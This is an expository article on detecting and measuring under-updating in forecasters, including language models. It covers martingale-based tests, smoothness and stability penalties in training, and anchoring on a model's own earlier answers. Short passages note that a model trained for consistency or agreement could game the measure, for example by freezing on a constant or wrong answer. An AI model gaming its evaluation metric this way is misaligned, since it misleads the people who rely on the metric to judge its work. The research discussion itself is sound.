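Very little total movement in one sequence is not proof that a forecaster updates too little. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who wins unless he makes a gaffe, with a tiny chance of one each day. If he gets through the campaign without one, a correct forecast that he will win rises in hundreds of tiny steps, and the squares of those steps add up to almost nothing. The test needs many sequences, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when the total movement across them is at least 3.

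With enough data, this test can detect small faults. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to the baseball website Fangraphs, whose algorithm estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. Over 11,753 games, the estimates moved about 7% less than their uncertainty fell. From this they could conclude that the algorithm updated slightly too little, without knowing how it worked.

They also compared the movement test with a test for correlation between revisions, using simulated forecasters that gave each piece of evidence too little weight. With 100 sequences, the movement test detected the fault 63% of the time and the correlation test 14% of the time. With 30 sequences, the rates were 25% and 8%. These forecasters never returned to evidence they had underweighted, so their revisions showed little correlation. The results could well differ for a model on a straight-line path, which spreads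 each revision over several dates.

Random noise makes stickiness harder to detect with either the regression or the movement test. If a model's second forecast is too high by chance, the revision is too high and the later error is too low by the same amount, which makes their average product smaller. In the rate-cut question with k = 0.8, noise with a standard deviation of 14 points brings the average product to zero, and the forecaster passes both tests. A remedy that works for language models but not for people is to run the model twice on the same evidence and calculate the revision from one answer and the error from the other, so that the independent noise averages out. This doesn't remove noise that the two runs share, such as the effect of a misleading article included in both.

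### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues designed their test for language models, and it doesn't need outcomes. It regresses the change in a belief on the belief's starting level:

Δb = β0 + M × b + noise

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which is zero on average for a forecaster with the martingale property. A positive M means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the model's forecasts move further in the direction they already leaned. He et al. call this *belief entrenchment*.

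They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. Some were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Others came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. The rest asked whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They ran each model with no added instruction, with an instruction to question its own opinion, and with an instruction to argue only for what it already believed. The model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself.

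With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instruction had a positive score. The three exceptions were all in paper reviewing, under the instruction to defend the existing belief. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. The reported average for paper reviewing is 0.086, but it was calculated without the minus signs of the three exceptions. With the signs included, it is 0.057. A score of 0.037 means that if one belief starts 50 points above another, its next change will on average be about 2 points further upward than the other's. This is the effect of one reasoning step, and a chain of reasoning has many.

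Telling the models to be critical barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it. Debate reduced entrenchment. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

In these experiments, a second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step, including a starting belief for a blank first step. The models being tested didn't state these probabilities themselves. The second model's ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of other language models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who between them rated fewer than 40 problems. He et al. conclude that judge bias is very unlikely to explain the results. The agreement shows that the ratings track something in the text, but the judges could still share a tendency to start near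 the middle and grow more confident as they read.

That habit matters because a forecaster can get a high score by improving. Suppose the right answers to two questions are 90% and 10%. A model first gives 70% and 30%, then revises them to 90% and 10% after reasoning. Its beliefs moved in the direction they already leaned, and M is 1, but the model was only correcting answers that were too cautious.

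He and colleagues found evidence that entrenchment is usually harmful. Across their forecasting set-ups, those with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, even after controlling for the model, the instruction and the form of reasoning. Answering 50% every time would earn a Brier score of 0.25. With step-by-step reasoning, a set-up with a score of zero would do slightly better than that, and one with a score of 0.04 would do worse. The comparison ignores the sign of the score, so it links accuracy to predictable movement in either direction. The models were also barely better than chance on these questions.

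Entrenchment and under-updating are different faults. If a forecaster makes a share k of every warranted revision, its average revision from any starting level is k times the average warranted revision. The latter average is zero, so M is zero whether k is 1 or 0.1. The sticky forecaster of the A-split therefore passes, at least until the outcome arrives. Conversely, a forecaster could respond fully to every piece of news but also add 2 points whenever it stood at 70% and subtract 2 whenever it stood at 30%. Its M would be 0.1 even though it wouldn't under-update.

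The two faults overlap when a sticky forecaster catches up. A forecast that has risen partway to its correct level tends to keep rising, which pushes M above zero. But starting levels differ between questions for many other reasons, which dilutes the slope. The correlation between revisions detects the same pattern more directly.

He et al. studied only how beliefs change while a model reasons without new evidence, and they leave the response to outside evidence for future work. Their results show that reasoning can move a model's beliefs in a predictable direction, but don't give a value of k for any model.

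### Checking forecasts made on the same day

Another kind of test asks a forecaster several related questions at once. One of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues tested, the expected-evidence check, is the martingale property applied to hypothetical news. If F is the forecast, P the event and Q a possible piece of evidence, then

F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not-Q) × (1 − F(Q))

Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by treating the forecasts as prices and calculating the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. A forecaster fails if that profit is at least as large as it would be against someone who gave an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the expected-evidence check on 47% of the sets built from prediction-site questions and 45% of those built from news articles.

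Failing this check is a poor guide to accuracy. Across the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, the correlation between violations and Brier scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.77, depending on the questions and the measure of violations. A related rule is that the probability of two events both happening must equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Violations of that rule correlated much more strongly with Brier scores, from 0.69 to 0.92.

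Sticky forecasters can also pass the expected-evidence check. In the rate-cut question, the inflation figures have a one-in-three chance of supporting a cut. A forecaster with k = 1/2 might say it would answer 55% if they do and 17.5% if they don't. The weighted average is 30%, the same as its current forecast.

The hypothetical answers are more useful if someone keeps them to compare with later forecasts. Suppose the forecaster says on 1 March that figures like these would justify 80%, but says only 55% when they arrive. The difference reveals the stickiness months before the bank decides. This works only if training has shrunk the forecaster's actual updates without also shrinking its hypothetical ones, which no general argument guarantees.

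### The frozen forecaster

Suppose central banks cut rates in 30% of cases like this one, and a forecaster says 30% on every date for every such question. Its k is zero, so it is as sticky as possible.

A forecaster that starts at 30% and never revises leaves no revisions to correlate or to use as the predictor in the error regression. Its movement and uncertainty reduction before the outcome are both zero. When the outcome is included, the average movement is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, which equals the initial uncertainty. Its Martingale Score is zero if it starts at different levels on other questions and never changes those either. It passes the expected-evidence check by answering 30% whatever the hypothetical news. It also passes an ordinary calibration check, because the events it calls 30% likely happen 30% of the time. Paleka and colleagues make a similar point about a forecaster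 that answers 50% to everything, and warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to exploit the measure.

The tests fail here because they compare a forecaster's numbers only with each other or with the overall frequency of outcomes. Detecting the frozen forecaster requires the news it ignored. Sorting the outcomes by inflation figures would show that the bank cuts rates 80% of the time after one set of figures and 5% of the time after the other, though the forecast was 30% in both cases.

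Most news doesn't fall into such clear categories, but a second forecaster can summarise it in a single forecast, f. This forecaster sees the same evidence and has no stake in the old answer. If f is correct, then k = (p1 − p0)/(f − p0). For the frozen forecaster, k is (30 − 30)/(80 − 30) = 0. This test doesn't require waiting for an outcome.

A noisy fresh forecaster makes others look sticky. Suppose f is right on average but has random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. In the rate-cut question, regressing the revisions on f − p0 would then give a k of about 0.76 for a perfectly responsive forecaster. A fresh forecaster that overreacted would also make others look sticky.

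When outcomes are available, the fresh forecast can instead replace the revision in the error regression:

Y − p1 = a + c(f − p0) + noise

When f is correct, the slope c is 1 − k, which is 1/2 for the sticky forecaster in the A-split and 1 for the frozen one. The slope doesn't become erratic as k approaches zero. Random errors in f can bring it closer to zero, but they can't make a correct forecaster look sticky, because a correct forecaster's errors are unrelated to anything it could have known.

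A copy saved before the agreement training makes a better fresh forecaster than the trained model with its earlier answer hidden, because the trained model can be sticky even without seeing that answer. The saved copy may have its own stickiness, though. If both models made only half of each warranted revision, the direct comparison would give k = 1 and miss the problem. The regression on outcomes would still detect it, with a slope of 1.

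## What smoothness penalties did to trained models

Nobody seems to have trained an event forecaster to agree with its later self and then measured its response fraction. The closest evidence comes from several models trained to make successive predictions agree on other tasks, such as scoring a half-read text or forecasting sales. The results range from clear improvements to forecasts that are worse than never updating.

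### Scoring half-written answers

Chatbot developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as a person would. It learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better. Training normally uses only the score after the last token (a word or part of a word), so the scores at earlier tokens are close to meaningless. Nikulkov wanted the score at any point to equal the expected final score, given the text so far. This is the martingale property, with each token as the new information instead of a piece of news.

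Write r(t) for the score after token t, r(T) for the final score, and sg[ ] for a value that a stop-gradient holds fixed. Nikulkov adds two terms to the usual loss:

smoothness = sum of (r(t) − sg[r(t+1)])²

lookahead = sum of (r(t) − sg[r(T)])²

The smoothness term pulls each score toward the next one, as temporal-difference learning does, and the lookahead term pulls each score directly toward the final one. The usual loss ties the final score to people's preferences, because it falls as the final score of the answer people preferred rises above the other's.

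Without the stop-gradient, Nikulkov notes, the smoothness term has a different optimum:

r(t) = (r(t−1) + E[r(t+1)]) / 2

This rule produces the straight-line path derived earlier. With the stop-gradient, the optimum is E[r(t+1)] alone. Nikulkov also wanted to keep the added terms from damaging the final scores.

The smoothness term penalises every change in score, whether or not the new token matters. Nikulkov accepts this because most tokens are filler, and proposes adjusting the term's weight to manage the trade-off on informative tokens. With small weights (0.1 on smoothness and 0.01 on lookahead), accuracy on full answers changed by at most 0.6 percentage points across seven base models. Accuracy after half of each answer rose from 48–60% to 58–89%, where 50% is chance. The scores could still move sharply. When an answer listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the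 score dropped at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct ones followed.

Nikulkov then varied the weight on smoothness alone, using Llama 3.1 8B:

| Smoothness weight | Accuracy, full answer | Accuracy, half answer | Mean squared step | Mean squared gap to final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 53.4% | 7.98 | 11.41 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 61.1% | 0.05 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 91.9% | 75.5% | 0.03 | 3.45 |
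| 3 | 91.5% | 82.1% | 0.01 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 87.3% | 76.7% | 0.01 | 1.09 |

A penalty weight of 0.1 removed more than 99% of the squared movement and barely reduced accuracy. Nearly all of that movement must have been noise, which makes sense because ordinary training never trains the middle scores. An event forecaster's forecasts are already meaningful before any penalty is applied, so a penalty has less noise to remove. Raising the penalty weight from 3 to 10 lowered both accuracies. The method holds its targets fixed, so the penalty probably harmed the final scores through the model weights that all the scores share.

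These figures aren't enough to determine k, because both accuracies depend only on which of two answers scores higher. If a penalty halved every difference between scores, the accuracies would stay the same while the squared steps fell by three quarters. A model could therefore become quite sticky before its accuracy dropped.

Nikulkov also ran the lookahead term with and without the stop-gradient, and concludes that final accuracy degrades faster without it, but the published figures show the reverse. At a weight of 1, final accuracy was 72.8% with the stop-gradient and 83.8% without it, and the version without it did better at every weight from 0.03 up. The gaps between middle and final scores suggest that this contradiction isn't due to swapped labels. Training without the stop-gradient is two-way, meaning it closes those gaps from both ends, so it should leave smaller ones. The runs labelled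 as two-way do have smaller gaps at every weight (0.04 against 0.23 at a weight of 1). If the labels are right, the experiment supports the prediction that two-way training brings predictions closer together, but not the claim that a stop-gradient protects accuracy. Accuracy also varied erratically, rising from 72.8% to 79.7% when the weight on the one-way version tripled. Nikulkov reports that removing the stop-gradient also makes accuracy degrade faster with the smoothness term, but gives no figures.

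Another check tested whether the middle scores were expected final scores. The scores for preferred answers started too low and rose, while those for rejected answers started too high and fell. This is weak evidence of a fault, because correct forecasts show the same pattern when sorted by outcome. For example, among questions where the bank cut rates, a correct forecast of 30% on 1 March looks 70 points too low.

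A second result, which is harder to dismiss, is that a score's later change correlated positively with its current value, so high scores tended to keep rising relative to low ones. Nikulkov takes this as a sign that the model doesn't make full use of the text it has read. A model that under-updates and later catches up would produce this pattern, but Nikulkov doesn't report this correlation for a model trained without the penalties, so the penalties may not be the cause.

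### Classifying a text before reaching the end

Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, report the most favourable results. They train models to classify a text after every token, for example to judge from its first few words whether a film review is positive. The usual method trains each of these predictions on the true label, which is a noisy signal for the early ones. Maystre and colleagues replace the label with a mixture:

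target(t) = m × target(t+1) + (1 − m) × prediction(t+1)

The last target is the true label, and m is a number between 0 and 1. Setting m to 1 gives the usual method, while setting it to 0 trains each prediction only on the next one, except the last, which is trained on the true label. A stop-gradient holds all the targets fixed. The loss is cross-entropy, which penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave. Like squared error, it is lowest on average when the prediction equals the mean of its targets.

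This is one-way training, with no separate agreement term to compete with the label.

Maystre and colleagues tested a 125-million-parameter language model on four sets of texts. On medical abstracts with 23 possible topics, accuracy after four tokens rose from 30.5% with the usual method to 33.7%, and accuracy after the full text rose from 81.1% to 81.8%. Matching these results with the usual method took a model about ten times larger. On newsgroup posts, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 33.4% after four tokens but fell from 89.0% to 88.5% after the full text. That was the only one of the twelve main comparisons in which the usual method did better. The best value of m for full texts was between 0.8 and 0.98, which means looking roughly 5 to 50 tokens ahead.

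A simulation in the same paper helps explain the gain. Each run passes through several layers, visiting one of W states in each, and then ends in a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. For states in the first layer, training on the next prediction gives an expected squared error about W times smaller than training on outcomes, given enough data. Runs that start in different states can pass through the same states later, so the estimate for each first-layer state can use data from runs that never visited it.

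The new method also made successive predictions more alike. Most of the lost movement was probably noise, because the model's logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule, improved in most comparisons. A model that had become much stickier, and so responded too little to the text, would have scored worse.

The same approach can identify bad answers early. Maystre and colleagues trained a small model to predict, token by token, whether another model's attempt at a school maths problem would succeed. After eight tokens, it could distinguish a correct attempt from an incorrect one almost 70% of the time. By starting twice as many attempts and dropping the less promising half after ten tokens, they reached the same accuracy with 23% to 33% fewer tokens.

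Every text in these experiments had a label, and the last prediction was always trained on it. The gains are therefore good evidence for one-way training that ends in an outcome, but weaker evidence about training on questions that haven't resolved.

### Networks penalised for revising

Companies forecast the same month's sales several times, and each revision can force them to change orders or production plans. Some researchers therefore train forecasting networks to revise less. Caljon, Vercauteren and colleagues (2025), in *Using Dynamic Loss Weighting to Boost Improvements in Forecast Stability*, work with a loss that Jente Van Belle and others introduced in 2023:

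loss = (1 − λ) × error + λ × instability

The error term compares the forecasts with what happened, and the instability term compares this month's forecasts with last month's for the same future months. One network produces both sets of forecasts and the loss has no stop-gradient, so this is two-way training. Every forecast here has an outcome to match, whereas only the last forecast in the earlier derivation's chain did. A small λ should therefore leave k close to 1 on every date instead of spreading each revision along a straight line.

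Caljon and colleagues measure instability as the typical size of a revision, divided by the typical month-to-month change in the series. Like the movement test, this measures how much forecasts move, but it doesn't compare that movement to uncertainty. Lower scores are always better, so a forecaster that never revises gets a perfect zero. Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023), in *On Forecast Stability*, add a measure of the distance from the first forecast, which detects forecasts that drift a long way in small steps. Neither measure shows whether the changes were justified.

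Mild penalties made revisions smaller with little or no loss of accuracy. On 48,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, a λ of 0.025 lowered the error slightly, from 1.266 to 1.256, and made revisions 3% smaller. A λ of 0.275 made revisions 35% smaller and raised the error by only 0.6%. The same pattern had already appeared in 2023 in the first network trained with this loss, sometimes with a gain in accuracy.

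Caljon and colleagues suspected that a large fixed λ could trap a network early in training, since predicting the same number for everything is perfectly stable. They tried methods that change λ during training. One draws a new λ at random, up to 0.2, for each training step. On M4, it made revisions 17% smaller than the unpenalised network's and slightly lowered the error. Another method, which sets the weights from an estimate of how noisy each objective is, made revisions 74% smaller but raised the error by 21%.

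They also found that the two objectives usually pulled the network in similar directions during training, and pointed out that forecasts with no error would never change. But only a forecaster who foresees the outcome can make forecasts with no error. When the outcome is uncertain, the two objectives must conflict at some point.

That conflict is clear in the work of Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*. Their network forecasts a full range of possible values with a probability for each. For the error they use the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for such forecasts. For the instability they use the average distance between matching percentiles of two successive forecasts. They tested it on the M4 series and on daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products from a later competition, M5:

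| Increase in error | Reduction in movement, M4 | Reduction in movement, M5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 65% |
| 2.5% | 44% | 78% |
| 5% | 57% | 86% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |

The first 1% increase in error comes with a large reduction in movement, but each further reduction adds more error. At a λ of 0.875, the error on M4 was 47% higher than without a penalty. Keeping the unpenalised network's first forecast for each month and never revising it raised the error by 29%. On M5, the increases were 14% and 4%.

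A heavy penalty was therefore worse than freezing the first forecast. In the idealised derivation this can't happen as long as outcomes still have some weight, because the first forecast stays correct and the worst result is never revising it. In real networks, the first forecast did not stay correct. Van Belle and colleagues explain that too much stabilisation during training flattens the forecasts, whereas freezing keeps the first forecast of a network trained only for accuracy.

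The two data sets also differ in how much accuracy depends on revising. Never revising makes forecasts 4% less accurate on M5, so recent sales add little to a forecast made two weeks earlier. On M4 it makes them 29% less accurate, and the same loss of accuracy yields a much smaller gain in stability. Event forecasting is likely to resemble M4 more than M5, since one report can change the right answer by 50 points.

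### When smoothing improves a forecast

Researchers in this field may want some under-updating, because revisions are expensive. Van Belle and colleagues simulate a shop that orders stock three periods ahead and can change the order twice, at a rising price. One forecaster's average error is 4 units on the first date, 2 on the second and 1 on the third, always on the same side of the truth. The other forecaster's errors are the same size, but its second error is on the opposite side, so the two are equally accurate. The steadier forecaster earns the shop between 0.8% and 3.5% more, except when the shop waits until the last date to order.

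But the steady forecaster closes half of the remaining gap at each revision (k = 0.5), and the unsteady one moves one and a half times the gap (k = 1.5). The simulation leaves out a forecaster with k = 1, which would move 4 units to the truth on the second date and then stop, while the steady one moves 3 units in total and is still wrong.

There is also a case for smoothing that doesn't depend on the cost of revisions. Suppose a forecaster starts from the correct probability, and its raw revision is the warranted revision plus a random misreading of the news. The warranted revisions have variance V, and the misreadings have variance s² and are unrelated to them. If the forecaster makes only a share k of each raw revision, its expected squared distance from the correct probability is

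(1 − k)² V + k² s²

The first part is the cost of ignoring real news, and the second is the cost of acting on noise. The sum is lowest at

k = V / (V + s²)

If warranted revisions are typically 20 points and misreadings 10 points, then V = 0.04, s² = 0.01 and the best k is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. At that k, the added Brier loss is 0.008, compared with 0.010 with no smoothing. Below a k of 0.6, the added loss is higher than with no smoothing, and at 0.5 it is 0.0125.

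Godahewa and colleagues tested this kind of smoothing directly. They leave the network as it is and publish a weighted average of the last published forecast and the new one. A weight of 0.2 on the old forecast corresponds to a k of 0.8. For a neural network called N-BEATS on the M4 series, the results were:

| Weight on the old forecast | Error | Typical revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.638 | 0.307 |
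| 0.2 | 0.634 | 0.275 |
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.210 |
| 0.6 | 0.651 | 0.147 |
| 0.8 | 0.683 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.753 | 0 |

A weight of 0.2 gave the lowest error, but the improvement was under 1%. Training on outcomes should already teach a network to discount its own noise, but this network evidently still had some left. With the same weight, a simpler regression model's error on the same series rose slightly, from 0.791 to 0.798. That model improved a little on the Walmart sales. Whether smoothing helps, and how much, depends on the forecaster and the data.

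Noise may also explain why mild penalties hurt accuracy so little in the 2026 experiments. With the Brier score and no noise, the added loss grows with the square of the share of movement removed. Never revising made forecasts score 29% worse on M4, so by that rule a 30% cut in movement should have made them about 2.6% worse, but it made them 1% worse. The comparison is rough because those experiments used a different score.

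The best k also depends on the kind of news. With misreadings of 10 points, it is 0.96 for news that typically warrants a 50-point revision and 0.2 for news that typically warrants a 5-point revision. A forecaster that applied 0.8 to both would respond too little to the major news and too much to the minor news. In the idealised derivation, a single penalty on squared revisions shrinks both kinds of revision by the same factor, so it can't by itself give each kind of news its own k.

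### Stability when no news arrives

The diffusion language models in *Time Is a Feature* receive no outside information between drafts, so rewarding steady answers can't teach them to ignore any. Their later drafts are better on average, but many of the changes are mistakes. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote short responses to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its final answer was right on 68.5% of the problems. It had the right answer at some step on 80.5%, so it reached and then lost a correct answer on 12%.

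The agreement reward produced its largest gain on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Average accuracy rose by 24.7 percentage points, compared with 15.1 points for a reward based on correct answers. On GSM8K, the agreement reward raised accuracy by less than 1 point.

A model could also earn this reward by settling on a wrong answer in the first draft and keeping it. The higher scores suggest that this wasn't the main effect, though the trained models still dropped some correct answers partway through. Their responses were also shorter, and that alone may have left less room for changes.

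## When the later forecast can see the earlier one

A forecaster can be sticky even if nobody has rewarded it for agreeing with itself. Forecasting systems often put the earlier forecast into the model's *context*, the text it reads before answering, so that it doesn't have to repeat its research. The model can then stay near the old number by partly copying it.

A stop-gradient doesn't help with this, because a later forecast that already leans on the earlier one is a bad target from the start.

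### How copying hides early errors

Suppose the forecaster sees p0 on the second date and answers with a weighted average of that number and the right answer:

p1 = (1 − k)p0 + k q1

Now let the earlier forecast be wrong by e, so that p0 = q0 + e. The revision is k(q1 − q0 − e), and the expected squared gap between the forecasts is

E[(p0 − p1)²] = k² Var(q1) + k² e²

If the later forecast ignored the old number (k = 1), the error would add the full e² to the gap. At k = 0.2, it adds only 4% of that. At k = 0, it adds nothing, so every early forecast looks right.

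In the rate-cut question, the careless forecast of 50% on 1 March was 20 points too high, which added 0.04 to the expected squared gap when the later forecast was independent. With k = 0.2, the same error adds only 0.0016, raising the gap from 0.0050 to 0.0066. The correct forecast still earns the best reward, so an algorithm that rescales rewards could recover some of the signal. But random variation in the model's later answers doesn't shrink with the penalty. A standard deviation of 5 points adds 0.0025 to the expected squared gap, more than the careless forecast does.

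One-way training toward fixed labels has the same problem. After a first forecast of 50%, the labels average 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46%, so training on labels collected once would move the forecast to 46% instead of 30%. Collecting new labels after each round would move it from 50% to 46%, then 42.8%, then 40.2%, removing a fifth of the remaining error each time. With k = 0, the forecast would stay at 50%.

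Giving some weight to the earlier forecast can be sensible. If the March evidence is no longer in the context, the March forecast may be the only summary of it, and a good forecaster would use it. If all the evidence is still there, the March forecast adds little beyond a second reading of the same facts.

### Numbers that carry no information

Most anchoring experiments use numbers from outside the model, often ones that deserve no weight. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, presented such numbers in two ways. For 60 questions, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number (are there more or fewer than 2,500 fjords in Norway?) and then gave its own estimate. For another 40, the model read an irrelevant statement before the question. For example, it read that a slot machine had stopped on 114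 and was then asked how much a pelican weighs.

For the higher-or-lower questions, they calculated an index by dividing the difference between the median answers after a high and a low anchor by the difference between the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answer moved as far as the anchor did. If a model averages the anchor with its own estimate, as in the formula above, the index equals 1 − k. In people, the index is typically 0.4 to 0.6. A higher-or-lower question counted as anchored if the difference between the answers was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. A question with an irrelevant number counted as anchored if the number's effect on the answer was statistically significant and averaged more than 20%.

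| Model | Index | Anchored by higher-or-lower question | Anchored by irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

The two models that reason at length before answering, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, had the lowest overall rates among the eleven tested, at 22% and 25%. The larger models mostly ignored the slot machine but still followed the number in the higher-or-lower question about a third of the time. That may be partly because a number in a question can look like a hint. The rates may also overstate anchoring somewhat, since both measures count shifts away from the anchor as well as toward it.

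It is unclear whether stronger models generally resist anchoring better, and *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites conflicting evidence. Takenami and colleagues saw less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations, while Lou and Sun found that it persisted in stronger GPT models, even when the prompt told them to reason step by step or ignore the anchoring number.

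Jhang's experiment gives models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same number either as the output of an unrelated random generator or as a figure from a reliable source. Each number is the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5. A model that weighed numbers by their source would follow the reliable figure more closely, though a model that already knew the answer could reasonably ignore both. An earlier forecast is more like the reliable source than the random generator, so a forecaster that follows it is not necessarily making a mistake.

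The size of the shift also depends on the model and the format. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six small, older models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, on questions such as what percentage of United Nations members are Asian countries. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 moved the models' expected answers by a median of 7 points. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, anchoring moved people's answers to a similar question about African countries by 20 points.

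Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, showed four models a slot-machine number as an anchor, then had them choose among nine numerical answers. In all four, the average answer moved toward the anchor, by 2% to 20% of the range of options. They also cite an earlier finding by Owusu and Feldman that models resist anchors when confident and are susceptible when unsure, whether or not their answer is right. If that carries over to forecasting, anchoring would be a particular problem there, because even a good forecaster is often unsure.

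### Where the pull arises inside a model

Huang and colleagues traced how an anchor affects Llama 3.1 8B's answers to ten questions. They ran the model with and without the anchor, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured how far the answer changed. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer mainly through the early layers, before the middle of the network.

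Owusu and colleagues ranked the connections between each model's components by how much each seemed to shift the balance between the correct answer and the anchor's answer, then tested how much of the anchoring effect the top-ranked connections accounted for. On a scale where 1 means recovering the whole effect with very few parts, the best method for connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, while the methods for components scored 0.36 to 0.71. Anchoring therefore seems to depend more on routes through the network than on a few biased parts. These routes were in the early layers of the Llama models, consistent with Huang and colleagues' result, but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models.

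High and low anchors shared about two thirds of their most important connections, and the connections found for one worked almost as well for the other. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the low-anchor effect, but the top 5% from the version trained to follow instructions recovered only 29% of it. A repair aimed at particular connections might therefore stop working after more training, possibly including training on agreement.

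Attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a prompt contributes to the answer, don't always match how a model's answers change. Valencia-Clavijo split each prompt into four fields and scored the possible answers with every combination of fields present or absent. Answers from GPT-Neo 125M, one of the smaller models, usually moved toward the higher anchor, but the anchor field's measured contribution usually fell. This may be partly because the measure averages over all 101 possible answers, so an anchor that made high answers more likely and low ones less likely could have an average contribution near zero.

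### Prompts that failed to remove anchoring

Huang and colleagues also tried several remedies on two small models. The table gives the share of all questions that still counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 40% |
| Tell the model to think carefully | 37% | 43% |
| Supply background knowledge | 51% | 40% |
| Let the model refine its answer | 38% | 48% |
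| Fine-tune on unanchored conversations | 33% | 37% |
| Set a standard first, then answer | 25% | 41% |

Differences of a few points mean little with about 100 questions. Asking the models to be careful didn't help, and extra background made Llama considerably worse. The last remedy, which has the model work out how to judge the question before answering, helped Llama. It lowered Qwen's anchoring from 43% to 35% on higher-or-lower questions but raised it from 35% to 50% for irrelevant numbers.

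Making a number harder to copy isn't a reliable fix either. Jhang had models answer probability problems on smaller response scales. The answers matched percentages in the prompt far less often, but were further from the correct probability.

### A model's own earlier answer

Seeing its own last forecast may affect a forecaster differently from seeing a slot machine's number. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Their method relies on erasing the memory of an earlier answer, which experimenters can do with a model but not with a person.

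Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's choice, opposed it or was blank. Gemma then answered again, with its first answer either shown or replaced by "xx".

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% when hidden and 39.2% when visible. With blank advice and a visible first answer, Gemma never changed its answer.

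Kumaran and colleagues also compared Gemma's final confidence in its first choice with what Bayes' rule would give, based on its initial confidence and the adviser's accuracy:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposes | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma 21 percentage points too confident, although the answer gave it no new information. When the answer was hidden, Gemma overreacted to opposing advice. The response fraction k, which is how far its confidence moved divided by how far it should have moved, was 2.58 after opposing advice and 1.1 after supporting advice.

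Suppose a model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Bayes' rule lowers the 80% to 63%, but with k = 2.58 the model's confidence would fall to about 37% and it would switch sides. The exact value of k may be unreliable, because the ratio divides by a very small number when the adviser is barely better than chance. But the average confidence in the table shows the same overreaction.

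The two biases partly cancelled out. When advice opposed its first answer, Gemma's confidence was much closer to correct if it could see that answer than if it couldn't. Hiding an earlier forecast therefore won't necessarily bring k to 1, because seeing the forecast may have been offsetting an overreaction.

Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for the reluctance to change:

- **Plain copying.** On an easy task, picking the even number out of two, they replaced Gemma's first answer with a wrong one. Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. It was therefore still reading the question.
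- **A preference for text over memory.** They invented cities and put all the latitudes in the prompt, so that Gemma needed no outside knowledge. The effect remained, with 17.2% changes when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.
- **Attachment to its own answer.** They told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model. The effect disappeared, with 33.2% changes when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

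The last result suggests that a model's reluctance to abandon its own answer differs from slot-machine anchoring, so a model could resist one and not the other. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck more to answers they could see. But these experiments used factual questions with two possible answers, and a forecaster that says 30% hasn't picked a side in the same way. An adviser's opinion also differs from news. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential to other people's views, which would explain an overreaction to advice but not necessarily to an inflation report.

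Sanz-Guerrero (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a similar effect of ownership. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it was to be correct reduced overconfidence and improved calibration by up to 26%, without retraining. A forecasting system could likewise label the old forecast as someone else's, but a model that defers to other people might then give it too much weight.

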